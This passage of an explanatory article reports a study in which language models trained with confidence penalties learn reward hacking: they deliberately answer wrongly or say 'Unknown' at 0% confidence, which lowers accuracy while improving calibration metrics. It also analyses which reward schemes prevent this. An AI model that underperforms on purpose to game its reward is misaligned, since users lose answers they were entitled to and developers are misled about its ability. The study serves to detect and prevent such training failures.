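| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports 0% confidence earns 0 in every column, so this beats an honest attempt wherever the honest attempt's entry is negative. A developer may not notice, because the model's accuracy on other questions can improve while it deliberately fails the hard ones.

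If a model is rewarded only by the Brier score, with no bonus for correct answers, answering wrongly on purpose never has a lower expected reward than trying. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of 0 only when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and it is far easier to give an answer that is certainly wrong.

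### What happened in training

*Beyond Binary Rewards* had shown a collapse of this kind only in an invented game whose prompt offered a worthless answer. Tan and colleagues looked for it on ordinary questions, with a prompt that told the model to maximise its score but did not suggest giving up. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on about 1,000 of its own responses to teach it the required format, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question. They used a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation.

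BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified, which resembles the version of HotpotQA from the RLCR experiments, includes both relevant sources for easy questions, one for medium questions and neither for hard ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
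| Correctness only | 67 | 42 | 66 | 63 | 43 | 21 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 67 | 41 | 65 | 63 | 42 | 20 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 67 | 0 | 65 | 53 | 23 | 10 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty, weight 1 | 63 | 0 | 65 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Pure Brier or logarithmic score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the penalty cut the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is expected if the model gives up mainly on questions it is unlikely to get right. For example, at the last training step, all eight responses to one question named the same company with 60% or 70% confidence. For another question, six responses were phrases such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and the other two were guesses with 60% and 70% confidence. For a third, the model gave up in all eight responses.

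The mathematics results fit the theory less well. On DeepMath, the model trained with the single Brier penalty was right 41% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.22. Under the doubled penalty, its answers would have earned about −0.04 on average, slightly less than giving up on every problem. But the collapse also included the easier third of the problems, where correctness-only training reached 53% accuracy and answering would have earned more than giving up.

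On BigMath, by contrast, the model trained with the doubled penalty kept answering the hardest third of the problems, with 32% accuracy. Its answers there earned about −0.10 on average, less than it would have earned by giving up. Perhaps it gave up too rarely in training for the algorithm to reinforce doing so, or the habit of answering carried over from the easier problems. Tan and colleagues leave open the question of when hacking appears.

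### Confidence metrics favour the model that gives up

The usual measures of confidence do not reveal the damage. These are the results for all of HotpotQA-Modified:

| Penalty added to the correctness reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 42% | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Doubled Brier | 29% | 0.041 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
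| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 10% | 0.024 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all rank the three models in the reverse order of their accuracy. In the earlier examples, the Brier score penalized forecasters who withheld information or overstated their confidence, because the events they had to forecast were fixed. Here the model can make the events easier to forecast by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which improves all three measures. Accuracy alone would reveal the loss, as does the average RLCR reward in the last column.

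### Results for other models

Tan and colleagues repeated some of the runs with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and used another language model to judge how often each model abstained. On the hard questions of HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen3-4B abstained 6% of the time after correctness-only training, 53% with the doubled Brier penalty and 66% with the logarithmic penalty. Its accuracy, in the same order, was 21%, 14% and 11%.

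Gemma's abstention rate rose from 0.3% to 67% under the doubled Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic penalty, it rose only to 9%, and accuracy did not drop. According to the theory, the logarithmic penalty should have had the stronger effect. The Gemma runs lasted only 60 steps, so the model may not have had time to learn the strategy.

Qwen3-4B showed no hacking on DeepMath. It was right 79% of the time with the logarithmic penalty and 69% with the doubled Brier penalty, often enough that trying to answer correctly usually earned more reward than answering wrongly on purpose. The comparison with correctness-only training is of little use, because more than half of that model's responses broke the required format and its accuracy was only 45%.

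Non-hackable schemes did not always stop models from abstaining. After training with the ordinary Brier penalty, Qwen3-4B still abstained on 25% of the hard questions, compared with 27% before training, and its accuracy on the hard questions was 19%. This scheme never gives a higher reward for failing, but its reward for trying on very hard questions is weak, which may explain why most of the abstentions disappeared only when training rewarded correctness alone.

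### From overconfident to underconfident schemes

Non-hackable schemes still differ in how they penalize overstating or understating the true chance. The loss depends on the values of s(c) between the true chance and the reported one. When s is constant, as it is for the Brier penalty, an error of 20 percentage points loses the same amount in either direction. If s rises with confidence, overstating loses more than understating by the same amount, so a model unsure of its own chances does better to lean towards a low report. If s falls with confidence, it does better to lean towards a high one.

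Tan and colleagues built two families of schemes on this principle, with a number k that sets the strength of the bias. At the far underconfident end is the Brier-log hybrid, which comes from *BAS* (2026), a proposal for scoring models' confidence:

f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c)

The *BAS* score resembles half the RLCR reward at low confidence and a logarithmic score at high confidence. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. *BAS* justifies this heavier penalty by finding that rare errors made with very high confidence can make some models' confidence much less safe for users to act on than others', even when their ECE is similar.

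The middle columns of this table give the expected loss from misreporting a true chance of 50%. The last column gives the trained model's average confidence minus its accuracy on BigMath, in percentage points.

| Scheme | Loss from saying 30% | Loss from saying 70% | Overconfidence on BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Overconfident, k = 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 18 |
| Overconfident, k = 4 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 4 |
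| Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 |
| Underconfident, k = 4 | 0.038 | 0.055 | −4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.032 | 0.055 | 1 |

The models became less overconfident towards the bottom of the table, though not in strict order. The largest improvements came at the top, where the schemes hardly penalise misreporting in either direction. The model started out very overconfident, and a weak penalty may have left it that way. It is less clear that the direction of the bias matters, since the last four schemes all finish within five points of perfect agreement.

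Rewards at the underconfident end also risked lowering accuracy. Although the hybrid is non-hackable, it left Qwen2.5-3B with 26% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42% for correctness-only training. On the other datasets, its accuracy was only one to three points lower. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty for overconfidence favours low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are less likely to be right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

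The model's figures from before reinforcement learning support this explanation. It was right on 16% of DeepMath problems and stated 93% confidence on average. If it has a 16% chance of answering a question correctly and states 93% confidence, its expected reward is about −0.57 under RLCR and −1.3 under the hybrid, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The theorem guarantees that trying earns a higher expected reward than failing on purpose only once the model has learned to report its confidence honestly, so it does not cover a model whose confidence is still far too high.

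### Clipping low confidences

Another way to make a scheme safe is to forbid very low confidences, because the theorem's last condition then has to hold only at the lowest confidence the model can state. In Tan and colleagues' runs, the model wrote a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. This kept the logarithm finite but did not prevent hacking when the penalty had a weight of 1, because at the lowest confidence a right answer still earned 1 − ln 202, or −4.3, while a wrong one earned almost 0.

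They therefore also tried a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer given with the lowest confidence then earns exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less, so the model never gains reward by giving up. Accuracy on all four datasets stayed within about one percentage point of accuracy under correctness-only training. Preventing giving up with the weight kept at 1 would require a minimum confidence of about 27%, and with the doubled Brier penalty it would require 25%. The model's reported confidence could then no longer show users that an answer is very unlikely to be right.

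### When a developer wants the model to abstain

A medical or legal service may prefer "not enough information" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. For such cases, Tan and colleagues describe how to turn a non-hackable scheme into one that encourages abstention below a chosen threshold t. They subtract f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones.

However, this places the lowest point of V at t, and a model that can give up by answering wrongly on purpose will also do so at chances somewhat above t. If the developer starts from the RLCR reward and sets t = 25%, an honest model's expected reward is (p − 0.25)², while giving up earns 0.0625, so giving up is better for every chance below 50%. The resulting scheme is the same as the doubled Brier penalty, on a different scale. To make trying and giving up earn the same expected reward at a chance t,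 a developer can instead give the Brier penalty a weight of 1/(1 − t), which is 4/3 for a threshold of 25%.

### Failures that only look like hacking

In three runs on HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. In one response, the model named the right company, explained that a source stated the answer directly, and then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think it was wrongly using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100.

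The researchers suggest that the reward reinforced the mistake because lower confidence earned more. This is plausible for the Brier run. The model began with 28% accuracy and an average confidence of 81%. For a question it has a 28% chance of answering correctly, the expected reward is −0.20 if it states 81% confidence and +0.05 if it states 10%. Once nearly every response stated 10%, the algorithm had few higher values to compare it with. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes the same limitation. But one of the three runs used the correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence, so the reward cannot explain that case. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs, and they reported the repeats.

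Accuracy can fall without hacking. Training runs with two Llama models on BigMath collapsed under both hackable and non-hackable reward schemes, with sudden spikes in the training loss. The evidence for hacking is stronger on HotpotQA-Modified, because accuracy there fell mainly on hard questions and the drop came with answers such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence.

The largest model in the main results had only 4 billion parameters. The tables give one run for each combination of model, dataset and reward, so the size of an individual effect could change in a repeat. Automatic grading also adds some error. On HotpotQA, a program accepted an answer if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer. Rejecting correct answers would lower the apparent chance of success and make giving up slightly more attractive.
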